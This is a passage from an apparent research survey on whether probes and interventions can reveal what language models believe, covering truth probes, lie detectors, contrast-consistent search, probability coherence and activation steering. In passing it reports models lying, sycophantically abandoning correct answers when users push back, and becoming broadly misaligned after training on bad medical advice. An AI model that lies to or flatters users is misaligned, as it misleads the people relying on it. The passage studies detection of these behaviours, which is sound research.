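Sturgeon and colleagues had models role-play characters from the past, because we know roughly what such people got wrong. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted and 120 on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Every statement is false today, so a pure truth detector should score the two groups about the same, while a detector of the character's views should score the first group much higher.

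The probe readings only partly followed the character. They favoured the statements that the character would have accepted, whichever method Sturgeon and colleagues used to induce it. But even after fine-tuning on in-character conversations, those statements scored only 0.43 on the scale from false (0) to true (1), up from about 0.38. Statements that were true then and now scored 0.86. The character's statements may have started as high as 0.38 because the mistakes of past scientists sound more plausible than most falsehoods.

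The model's behaviour under challenge showed the same ordering. It defended 65% of the claims that were true in both periods, 14% of the character's mistaken beliefs, and 0.5% of the falsehoods that the character would have rejected. More thorough character training, which included self-descriptions written in character, had a larger effect. After it, the model defended 62% of the character's mistaken beliefs, and the readings for them rose by 0.12. Training on bad medical advice, which makes models broadly misaligned, raised the readings for falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of its misaligned falsehoods. Ordinary role-play is thus shallow by both measures, but the more thorough character training goes deeper by the behavioural test, while the training on bad medical advice goes deeper by the probe.

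This design separates the character's beliefs from modern knowledge, but it does not separate the truth from the model's own beliefs, because the model presumably already correctly represented most of the statements as false before training. Readings that stay low could therefore come from a detector of either the truth or the model's beliefs.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, also object that Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message, so it is unclear whether the model would have made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statements in the model's turn, but the model still had not written them. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 replies that three models wrote themselves, some as ordinary assistants and some as characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician.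 They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a correct reply above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance level and 0 means it ranks every incorrect reply above every correct one.

Most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. However, the correct replies all came after the assistant's instructions and the false ones came after a character's, so a probe could score well by recognizing the instructions. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both replies after the character's instructions, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44. Further tests suggested reasons for these drops. In one, the instructions described a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, and some probes partly followed Nora's belief. In another, only the wrong answer obeyed a formatting instruction, and all but one of the earlier probes ranked it above the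 correct answer. A new probe, trained partly on examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly, scored about 0.98 with either arrangement of the replies.

Even that probe may detect truth instead of belief. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a reply that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. But they discarded every question the assistant got wrong, so the assistant's beliefs in their data are always true.

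Longer conversations can move readings much further than Sturgeon and colleagues found. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated right from wrong answers to general questions, even when the prompt announced an "opposite day" on which answers should be reversed. They then replayed a conversation in which a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Readings barely changed for general science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic. A science fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. The facts had not changed, so the direction was not tracking truth on these topics. If it was tracking the model's beliefs, a few pages of dialogue had reversed them.

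### What other people believe

Language models process a lot of text about people who are mistaken, and predicting it well requires keeping track of their mistakes. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories to test whether a model does this. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement about the milk and labeled the statement twice, once for whether it was true according to Noor and once for whether it was true in the story. The two labels differ only in the version where Noor is mistaken.

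Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B, the separate units of each layer's attention mechanism. Probes on many heads could decode what was true in the story. For Noor's view, most were no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Changing the activations along directions found by such probes raised the model's accuracy on questions about mistaken characters from 33% to 66%, but lowered it from 95% to 85% for characters who were right. So the model appears to use the distinction between a character's view and the truth to some extent. Zhu and colleagues describe the label for what is true in the story as the model's own belief, but the two would differ if the model misread the story.

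Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, asked how models keep a person's beliefs separate from reality. When told "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red", a capable model answers "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. The model might store "blue" with a tag marking it as Anna's belief, or it might store both colours without tags and work out which one to use when it reaches the question.

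Steele and colleagues tested this in three models by transplanting parts of the activations from one text into the processing of another. A few directions controlled the colour in answers about Anna's belief. Transplanting these directions into questions about the real cup moved the answer 87–95% of the way to the new colour, so they were not specific to belief. Other directions, at the position of the question, controlled whether the model answered from Anna's point of view or from the real one. The directions that switched answers about belief had little effect on answers about reality (0–16%). They conclude that the stored colour is not tagged as belief or reality, and that a separate mechanism chooses between the colours at the question.

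If so, a probe that reads "blue" from the stored colour detects the same kind of state whether the text presents blue as a fact or as Anna's opinion, so the reading identifies a content but not an attitude towards it.

A probe that reliably decodes "Anna believes the cup is blue" does not show that the model believes the cup is blue. A historian can accurately represent Ptolemy's view that the earth is at the centre of the universe without sharing it. If we treated every decodable opinion as the model's own, we would have to say that the model believes both that Noor's pitcher holds oat milk and that it holds almond milk. One of these could count as the model's belief because of its role in the model's own answers about the pitcher. Schouten and colleagues describe a similar worry about ordinary truth probes, which may have found what someone mentioned in the text would believe.

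### Why a truth probe might miss a false belief

A probe may return "false" for an implanted falsehood that the model believes because of how the probe was trained. If its training sentences include misconceptions that the model shares, labeling them false trains the probe to depart from the model's view. Without such sentences, the training doesn't determine what the probe will do when the model is wrong.

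Further training can also move the truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues found that after training on bad medical advice, the direction's cosine similarity to the original was only about 0.58, compared with about 0.97 after ordinary character training. They therefore trained a new probe for each altered model. The new probes work for uncontroversial facts, but it is a further assumption that their directions also fit the altered beliefs.

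A reading of "true" is easier to interpret, because it shows that the probe is not detecting only truth. But training on 40,000 documents about hot ovens also makes the sentence "Cakes bake at 450°F" more probable as text, so a detector of likely sentences would also change its reading. To tell a belief detector from a detector of likely sentences, researchers need an independent way to establish what the model believes. As *Did You Lie?* points out, any such method is already a kind of lie detector, so researchers can test their probes only on false beliefs that they can already detect another way.

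## Consistency tests: logic, probability and rephrasing

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation. These should add up to 1 but add up to 1.2, so they are inconsistent whether or not the claim is true. Unlike the experiments on false beliefs, this kind of test doesn't require an independent way to find out what the model believes.

### Two bets that lose together

We can see the problem by treating credences as prices. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in a claim should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the claim is true. If they also have a credence of 0.5 in its negation, they should be willing to pay $1.20 for tickets on both. Exactly one ticket will return a dollar, so they lose 20 cents whatever happens. If their credences added up to less than 1, they would lose money by selling both tickets at the matching prices. Philosophers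 call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Filbry, Melo and Gal explain in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) that credences are open to a Dutch book exactly when they break the basic laws of probability.

Incoherence reduces accuracy, so it matters even for a language model, which has no money to lose. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) measures incoherence as the distance to the nearest coherent credences. For credences of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation, these are 0.6 and 0.4. The paper cites a theorem that, if the measure of distance matches the scoring rule, the nearest coherent credences score better than the original ones whether the claim is true or false. With squared errors as the penalty, the original pair gets 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 if the claim is true and 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 if it is false, while the coherent pair gets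 0.32 or 0.72.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this kind of consistency to look for a model's beliefs. They worried that models trained on human text and human ratings would learn to repeat human errors, and that people could not always supply correct labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

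1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out with each answer. Call the text ending in "Yes" *x*⁺ and the text ending in "No" *x*⁻.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Normalise the activations. The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth, and the last word is the more obvious difference. Subtracting the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and doing the same for the "No" texts, removes what each group has in common.
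4. Train a linear probe to give each text a probability, *p*(*x*⁺) or *p*(*x*⁻), so as to minimise the average over all questions of

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. For 0.7 and 0.5 it is 0.2² = 0.04, the square of the guaranteed loss on the two bets. A probe could make this term zero by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises indecision. It is 0.25 for a probe that always gives 0.5, and 0.0001 for one that gives 0.99 and 0.01. The second term would not work alone either, because a probe could make it zero by giving every text 0.

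To answer a new question, the probe averages *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻). If *p*(*x*⁺) is 0.7 and *p*(*x*⁻) is 0.5, this gives 0.6, the nearest coherent credence. The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so the accuracy they reported could not fall below 50%.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was 71.2% accurate. Choosing the answer the model rated more probable, after correcting for any general bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and probes trained on labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested the method on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, with a series of wrongly answered questions placed before each new one. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy stayed at about 83%. The method seems to have found information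 about the right answers that the model's output no longer reflected.

Even a successful probe of this kind could show at best which answer the model favoured, not its credence. If the model were 60% confident in a claim, a probe that returned 0.6 for the claim and 0.4 for its negation would have a loss of 0.16, and training would push these outputs towards 0.99 and 0.01.

### Other features that satisfy the loss

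Burns and colleagues assumed that few features of a model other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not support this assumption, because a probe that tracks any yes-or-no property of questions can reach zero loss. Let *h* be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and define the probe by *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is then [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0.

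Suppose *h* is 1 when a question contains an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters and "Are snakes mammals?" has 16, so this probe answers "Yes" to both with complete confidence. Its loss is zero, as low as that of a probe that gets every answer right. A second theorem shows that we can take any probe and reverse its answers on whichever questions we like, without changing the loss. (This requires a small correction to the loss, which otherwise favours low probabilities.)

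The theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to count letters from a model's activations, and even if one can, training may not find it. Which feature training finds depends on what stands out in the activations, and that could be truth. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it is by adding distracting features to the prompts.

In the simplest experiment, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla processed film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Contrast-consistent search instead learned, from many random starting points, to tell with 100% accuracy which word was in the prompt. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted what Alice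 thought of the film instead of what the review said. The researchers caution that the probes may only detect whether the last word of the prompt matches the word Alice used, rather than represent her opinion.

In another experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion of the text being classified. The model had to identify the text's topic after seeing examples in which Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies, which she mislabeled because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes did well on the other topics, so they had not simply failed to learn the task.

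Farquhar and colleagues also compared the method with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most and uses no logic. The two methods gave the same answers much more often than their accuracies alone would predict. In an earlier analysis of Burns and colleagues' results, the simpler method was 97–98% as effective. Most of the success therefore seems to come from pairing the texts and subtracting the averages, not from the consistency requirement.

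Levinstein and Herrmann tested the method on simple sentences and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", using activations from LLaMA 30b. Linear probes reached a loss of 0.002 to 0.004, roughly what a probe would get by assigning a probability of 0.95 to one sentence in each pair and 0.05 to the other. Their accuracy was only 53% to 56%, where 50% was the lowest possible score. The probes were confident and almost perfectly consistent, but their outputs had almost no connection with truth. The failure is serious because these pairs fit the method's logical motivation better than the film reviews Burns and colleagues used.

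*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the activations into clusters, then normalising them to remove the features that separate the clusters, as Burns and colleagues' normalisation removes the difference between "Yes" and "No". This should help with "Banana" and "Shed", which split the activations into obvious groups, but it does not guarantee that the most prominent remaining feature is truth.

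### What richer logic could exclude

Contrast-consistent search uses only the relation between a claim and its negation. Hess and Levine propose training probes on many related claims at once, each worded in several ways, and penalising the distance between all the readings and the nearest coherent set. The readings would then also have to satisfy laws such as

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

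This would rule out many false candidates. The letter-counting probe would fail, because rewording a question can change the number of letters without changing the answer. A probe that tracks a random word at the end of the prompt would fail too.

Some rival explanations are harder to rule out. Levinstein and Herrmann worry, for example, that a probe might track whether most Westerners believe a sentence. If 60 people out of 100 believe A, 60 believe B and only 30 believe both, a probe that tracked majority opinion would label A and B true but "A and B" false. Researchers could catch this inconsistency if they tested enough claims on which people were divided, but they usually test uncontroversial claims, on which majority opinion would look consistent.

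Now suppose the probe tracked the share of people who believe a sentence. In this example, the shares are 0.6 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.3 for "A and B" and 0.9 for "A or B", which satisfy the law above exactly. If each person has a logically consistent opinion about every claim, the shares always obey the laws of probability, so no test based on those laws could distinguish them from the model's own credences. Real people are less consistent, and a demanding test might detect that. But the same test would also reject the model's real beliefs if they were equally inconsistent.

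Farquhar and colleagues expect the same problem with the beliefs of any character a model can simulate. A capable model may represent what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs will be roughly consistent. Burns has suggested that there might be few enough features of this kind to list them all and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues reply that models represent a very large number of features, and that other people's beliefs are especially useful for predicting text from the internet. Steele and colleagues' work on Anna's cup supports Farquhar and colleagues to some extent, since the models it studied kept track of a belief that differed from reality.

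Logical tests can rule out inconsistent candidates, but they cannot identify which of the consistent ones is the belief, so Herrmann and Levinstein do not rely on coherence alone.

### The probabilities that models state

Researchers can also test consistency without a probe, by asking a model how confident it is or seeing how often it gives the same answer. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that the usual test, calibration, is not enough. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a program that attached a confidence of 0.7 to every answer would be perfectly calibrated and would tell us nothing about any particular answer. Matta and colleagues therefore built a set of tests called CoherenceBench, with three axes:

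- *Structural coherence* is whether the confidences obey the laws of probability.
- *Faithfulness* is whether they stay the same when someone rewords a question or an answer.
- *Usefulness* is whether they match the facts, which includes calibration.

The tests were applied mainly to Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, and its confidence was estimated in three ways: by asking it for a number, by measuring the probability it gave to the word "True" when asked to check an answer, and by sampling 16 answers to see what share had the same meaning. With the first two methods, the model was nearly certain of almost everything, including several incompatible answers to the same question. Its confidences in those answers should have added up to 1, but the sum was off by about 5 on average.

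The sampling method gave more varied confidences and exposed a different failure. Anyone who can work out the answer to "What is the capital of the country where Toronto is?" can also answer "What is the capital of Canada?", so they should be at least as confident about the second question. On pairs like this, the model was more confident about the first question 31% of the time. Rewording a question also changed the model's confidence by 0.16 on average.

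The 31% may come from the sampling method, though Matta and colleagues describe it as incoherence in the model itself. Under their own framework, we can attribute a violation to the model's beliefs only when the method of estimating them passes the faithfulness tests, and the sampling method failed the test of rewording. Sixteen samples also give only a rough estimate. If the model would give its most common answer 80% of the time, the share in a sample of 16 will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, which is enough to put two similar confidences in the wrong order. Matta and colleagues did find that taking more samples increased the effect of rewording, so that effect is not just noise.

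Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated noise from incoherence more carefully. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, may be careful or careless. Given the records in the prompt, the probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, and the probability that it is careful is 0.258. The overall probability must then be

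0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, so the model could not see its other answers. Potash then compared the model's direct answer with the one its other numbers implied. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Measured in log-odds, the gap for Claude Haiku 5.5, the least coherent of the seven models, was more than four times as large as the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol.

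Potash then asked some questions in three wordings. A gap caused only by unstable answers will vary in size and direction across wordings and average out, while a gap caused by conflicting judgements will persist. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but Gemini's persistent gap was about two and a half times as large. Asking GLM several times and averaging its answers would remove most of its inconsistency, but Gemini would remain inconsistent. The estimates of the persistent gap are imprecise because they rest on 57 items.

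Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. This is partly automatic, since two different answers to the same question cannot both be right. The link is still useful because someone who does not know the answer can use it to spot where a model is unreliable. Longer reasoning did not make models more coherent.

Potash's models could compute each number from the records, and a model that computes them all correctly will be coherent as a result. Such coherence shows skill in reasoning about the prompt, but it is weaker evidence that the model has a single, stable view of the world across conversations. Filbry and colleagues came closer to testing that. They asked models about future events, such as whether a film would get a rating of 95% or higher on a review site, and looked for Dutch books among the answers to related questions. For example, the probability of a rating of at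 least 95% should not exceed the probability of a rating of at least 90%.

When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a new chat, they could construct a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. When they asked the same questions within one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 scenarios for a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B. They conclude that models know the rules of probability but lack a shared representation that persists between chats. Consistency within a chat may show only that the model can subtract, since a model with its earlier answer of 0.7 in context can work out that the claim's negation should get 0.3. The rates for separate chats may overstate the models' incoherence, because credences of 0.7 in a claim and 0.31 in its negation are open to a Dutch book even though they are nearly coherent.

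*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows. In earlier tests, models that were worse at the task could look less consistent because they made more mistakes. To avoid this, Tsujimura and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on which any option counts as correct, so that only a model's consistency with itself mattered. Size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did. The same training also led to more logical failures, so keeping to a belief and reasoning logically are at least partly separate abilities.

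### How much incoherence belief allows

People are not strictly coherent either. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, many people rated it more probable that a woman was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, yet they still had beliefs about her. Potash mentions a theory that such errors arise because people estimate probabilities by drawing a few mental samples. If so, someone's judgements could be incoherent even though the beliefs they sample from are coherent. The same may have happened with the 16 sampled answers.

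The amount and pattern of incoherence matter more than whether there is any. Someone who gives a claim 0.7 on Monday and its negation 0.5 on Friday leans towards the claim, and can move to something like 0.6 and 0.4 if we point out the conflict. The probe readings of Dies and colleagues were similar, in that small changes would usually have made them coherent. At the other extreme, if a model gave both a claim and its negation 0.9, or its answer depended entirely on the wording, we would have no good reason to say that it believed the claim rather than the negation. Most of the results for stated probabilities lie between these cases. A typical shift of 0.16 when someone rewords a question matters little for a claim that the model rates at 0.95, but it can reverse a verdict at 0.55.

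A person's beliefs also affect what they say on different occasions, so inconsistency between separate chats is a greater problem for attributing beliefs to the model than inconsistency within one chat. It is less of a problem if each conversation involves a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest it might, because only conflicts within a chat would then count as incoherence.

### When the probe is at fault

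A model may also be coherent even when a probe's readings are not. Hess and Levine suggest that a model's beliefs, when it has them, arise from many internal rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. If several probes at different layers give readings that are far from coherent, the model may have no belief about the claims, or the probes may have missed the right rules of thumb.

Changing the probe but not the model can help to decide between these explanations. Marks and Tegmark's probes, for example, worked much better after training on sentences together with their opposites, although the model's activations were the same. At least part of the trouble with negated sentences therefore came from the earlier probes.

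A probe can also be more coherent than the model. Contrast-consistent search trains a probe to be consistent, so the probe's consistency on its training pairs is not evidence that the model is consistent. To learn about the model, researchers would have to check the probe on logical relations that its training did not include, such as those between two claims and their conjunction. Even a probe that passed might be decoding the opinions of Alice, a character in the prompt, rather than the model's own.

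## Interventions: does the model use what can be decoded?

A probe can pass every consistency test and still read a state that has no effect on what the model writes. Researchers test for an effect by changing the state and observing the output. Neuroscientists reason in the same way. *Use and usability* gives the example of a brain area that responds to faces. Electrical stimulation of this area makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities. These effects are evidence that the area helps people recognize faces, which the area's response to faces alone could not show.

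Experiments on language models can be much more precise, because researchers can set any activation to any value and then run the rest of the computation.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Let *h* be a model's activations for one token at one layer, and let *r* be a direction of length 1, such as a truth direction. The reading along *r* is *r* · *h*. Suppose this reading is typically 2 for true sentences and −2 for false ones.

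Ablation removes whatever the activations hold along the direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*r* · *h*) *r*.

The reading is then 0 for every sentence, so later layers cannot use it to tell true sentences from false ones. Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead:

*h*′ = *h* + α*r*.

With α = 4, a typical false sentence gets the reading of a typical true one. In swapping, which researchers call activation patching, they run the model on input A, save some of the activations, and insert them at the same place while the model processes input B. They can swap the whole list or only the reading along one direction:

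*h*_B′ = *h*_B + (*r* · *h*_A − *r* · *h*_B) *r*.

*From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies two of these edits to truth. The researchers give a model a short statement, such as one that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and tell it to answer "Yes" if the statement is accurate and "No" if it isn't. If a direction encodes truth, adding it when the statement is false should turn "No" into "Yes", and ablating it when the statement is true should turn "Yes" into "No". The second prediction is open to question because, on Harding's account, removing information should leave a model undecided. A confident "No" would therefore suggest that the edit did more than remove information.

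### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used ablation to test whether BERT relies on the grammatical properties that probes can find in its activations. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited activations to BERT's final step, which predicts words, and measured how many words it still got right, compared with 94% before the editing.

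Removing a large part of the activations can do damage by itself, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. All figures below are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | Words right after removing the property | Words right after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
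| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT's final step depends on parts of speech. Phrase boundaries are also easy to decode, but removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by removal. Six is a small sample, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a model can hold a property in an easily decodable form without relying on it at that step.

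The evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles is weaker than the fall from 94% to 7% suggests. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 directions to eliminate this information, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. In another check, they gave the final step the correct labels for the removed property and retrained it. Accuracy recovered to 93% for the 45 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical roles, so removing grammatical roles had probably removed other useful information too.

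Whether a property matters also depends on the task. In the experiment above, BERT could see the words it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in BERT's training, it predicted 57.7% of them correctly. Removing information about where phrases start and end lowered its accuracy slightly, to 56.9% and 56.2% respectively, while removing random directions left it at 57.5% and 57.3%. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. If so, the boundary information decoded from the final layer is left over from that earlier use. Information about truth decoded from a model could be left over in the same way.

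### Switching truth values

Marks and Tegmark looked for where Llama 2 13B might represent whether a statement is true. They gave the model two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the model on the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from this run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time. Copying usually made little difference, but at some tokens and layers it made "TRUE" much more probable relative to "FALSE".

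Some of the influential activations were at the name of the city, and probably encode which city it is. Others were in late layers at the end of the text, where the model is about to give its answer. The rest were in between, at the last word of the statement and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this last group encodes a judgement of the whole statement, and they targeted it in their later edits.

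For those edits, they used directions trained on one subject to change the model's verdicts on another. They scaled each direction so that adding it would make the probe rate the average false training sentence like the average true one. They then added it to false sentences about Spanish words, such as one that says "fruta" means "goat", and subtracted it from true ones. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over the sentences. They measured the effect of adding the direction by

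(D for edited false sentences − D for false sentences) / (D for true sentences − D for false sentences).

If D were −0.8 for false sentences, 0.8 for true ones and 0.56 for edited false ones, the effect would be 1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means the model labels the edited false sentences "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. They used the same calculation for subtracting the direction from true sentences. They found directions either by fitting a probe to the labels or by their own method of subtracting averages.

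| Training text | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | fitting | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | averages | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
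| Likely and unlikely text | fitting | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Many of these effects are large, and they can extend beyond the subject a direction was trained on. For example, a direction learned from cities can reverse verdicts about Spanish words. But accurate probes did not always give effective directions. Probes from the two methods classified the Spanish sentences about equally well, yet in the smaller model the direction from averages had about twice the effect or more. Adding "smaller than" sentences to the training text made the probes more accurate on Spanish words but the 13B model's direction much less effective.

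The last row is harder to explain, because its directions came from the probes for likely text, which were generally poor at telling true sentences from false ones. Marks and Tegmark could not say why the directions worked so well. They suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood go together in the plain Spanish sentences (the correlation is 0.95), so an edit that made the model treat a sentence as likely might also make it call the sentence true. Repeating the edits on sentences with "not" would help test this explanation.

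### Steering a model as it writes

Marks and Tegmark changed a one-word verdict. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) uses a similar edit to make three related models, LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, answer questions more truthfully. Researchers use questions with answers that people have labelled true or false to choose attention heads and to find a direction in each head's activations that is associated with true answers. They then shift the activations of those heads along these directions whenever the model generates text.

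Attention heads may be better places to intervene than whole layers, even when whole layers are easier to decode. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied models that give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes to tell these cases from ones in which the model kept its answer. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to, reached 99.6% accuracy. A probe on the small neural network inside one layer reached 97.3%.

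Steering at these places helped little. When users challenged the unedited model, 42.6% of its second answers were correct. Steering the small neural network lowered this to 39.6%, while steering it in a random direction gave 45.1%. Steering the residual stream raised it to 46.9%, and steering a small set of attention heads in the middle layers raised it to 53.6%. So a probe with 97% accuracy gave a direction that was no better than a random one at changing the model's behavior.

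Genadi and colleagues also compared their direction with directions that earlier researchers had associated with truthfulness, and found little overlap. A model's tendency to stand by a correct answer therefore seems partly separate from whatever those earlier directions detect.

### What else an edit may change

A changed output shows that the edit had an effect, but not that the model normally uses the property. For example, the edit may have changed a different property, since truth directions overlap with others. In a test with "Yes" and "No" answers, a direction that only made the model more inclined to say "Yes" would pass. Researchers could check for this by asking whether a statement is *false*. Adding a direction that encodes truth should then produce "No", while adding one that encodes agreement should still produce "Yes". Harding requires that probes for other properties keep roughly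 the same readings for the same reason.

An edit may also push the activations to values that never occur when the model runs normally. The model's behaviour at those values is weak evidence of how it usually works. Genadi and colleagues saw this happen when they steered several layers at once, and the model sometimes produced nonsense such as "Most likely, but lemmas and leavers". Even edits that leave the text fluent can move a model away from its usual states. If those states lie along a curve, a straight push from one to another leaves the curve. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them 1* reproduces work from 2026 by Sarfati and colleagues that tries to avoid this by fitting the edit to the shape that the model's states form.

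### An edit that creates the pathway it seems to find

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a subtler problem. Swapping the reading along one direction can change the output as we would expect if the model used that direction, even when the model doesn't use it.

Suppose that a direction *d* differs between two inputs but that nothing later in the model responds to it. Suppose that another direction, *m*, could change the output but has the same value for both inputs. Makelov and colleagues call *d* disconnected and *m* dormant. Neither explains why the model treats the inputs differently. Now combine them, with *d* and *m* at right angles and each of length 1:

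*r* = (*d* + *m*) / √2.

Say that the reading along *d* is 3 for input A and −3 for input B, and that the reading along *m* is 0 for both. The readings along *r* are then 3/√2 and −3/√2, so *r* distinguishes the inputs. Swapping the reading along *r* from A into B gives

*h*_B′ = *h*_B + (6/√2) *r* = *h*_B + 3*d* + 3*m*.

The change along *d* has no effect because no later layer responds to it. But the value along *m* has gone from 0 to 3, which changes the output, and the model now behaves as if B had the property that distinguishes A. The edit has linked *d*, which indicates the property, to *m*, which can affect the output but which the model was not using.

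Makelov and colleagues found this in real models. In one task, a model reads something like "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to" and should continue with "Anna". They searched for directions that change the output when swapped, and found one in the small neural network in one layer. The direction seemed to encode the positions of the names, but earlier work had indicated that this network contributes almost nothing to the task.

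They also show that such a swap is roughly equivalent to a common way of editing facts by changing a model's weights. This could explain why other researchers found that those edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. It may also help explain why the models that Slocum and colleagues edited mechanistically took up only one aspect of a false fact. If an edit opens a new route to one answer, the model may not use that route for other tasks that depend on the same fact.

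They conclude that swapping can still be useful. In the same task with the names, they found another direction, this one in the residual stream, and further experiments on how the model processes it supported the view that it does carry the positions. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than a layer's small neural network, where many directions have no effect on the rest of the model and so could serve as *d*. This is some reassurance about Marks and Tegmark's results, which came from editing the residual stream.

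In the example, swapping has an effect only along a combination of *d* and *m*, not along either one alone. Researchers can therefore test the effect by removing the part of a direction that does not affect later layers. If the swap then stops working, the original effect was probably an illusion.

### When an edit does nothing

An edit that has no effect also doesn't settle whether the model uses a property. The model may represent the property in several places, so changing one makes no difference, or it may have backup components that become active when an edit disables the usual ones. Elazar and colleagues' procedure removes only what linear probes can find, so later layers might still have used something that remained.

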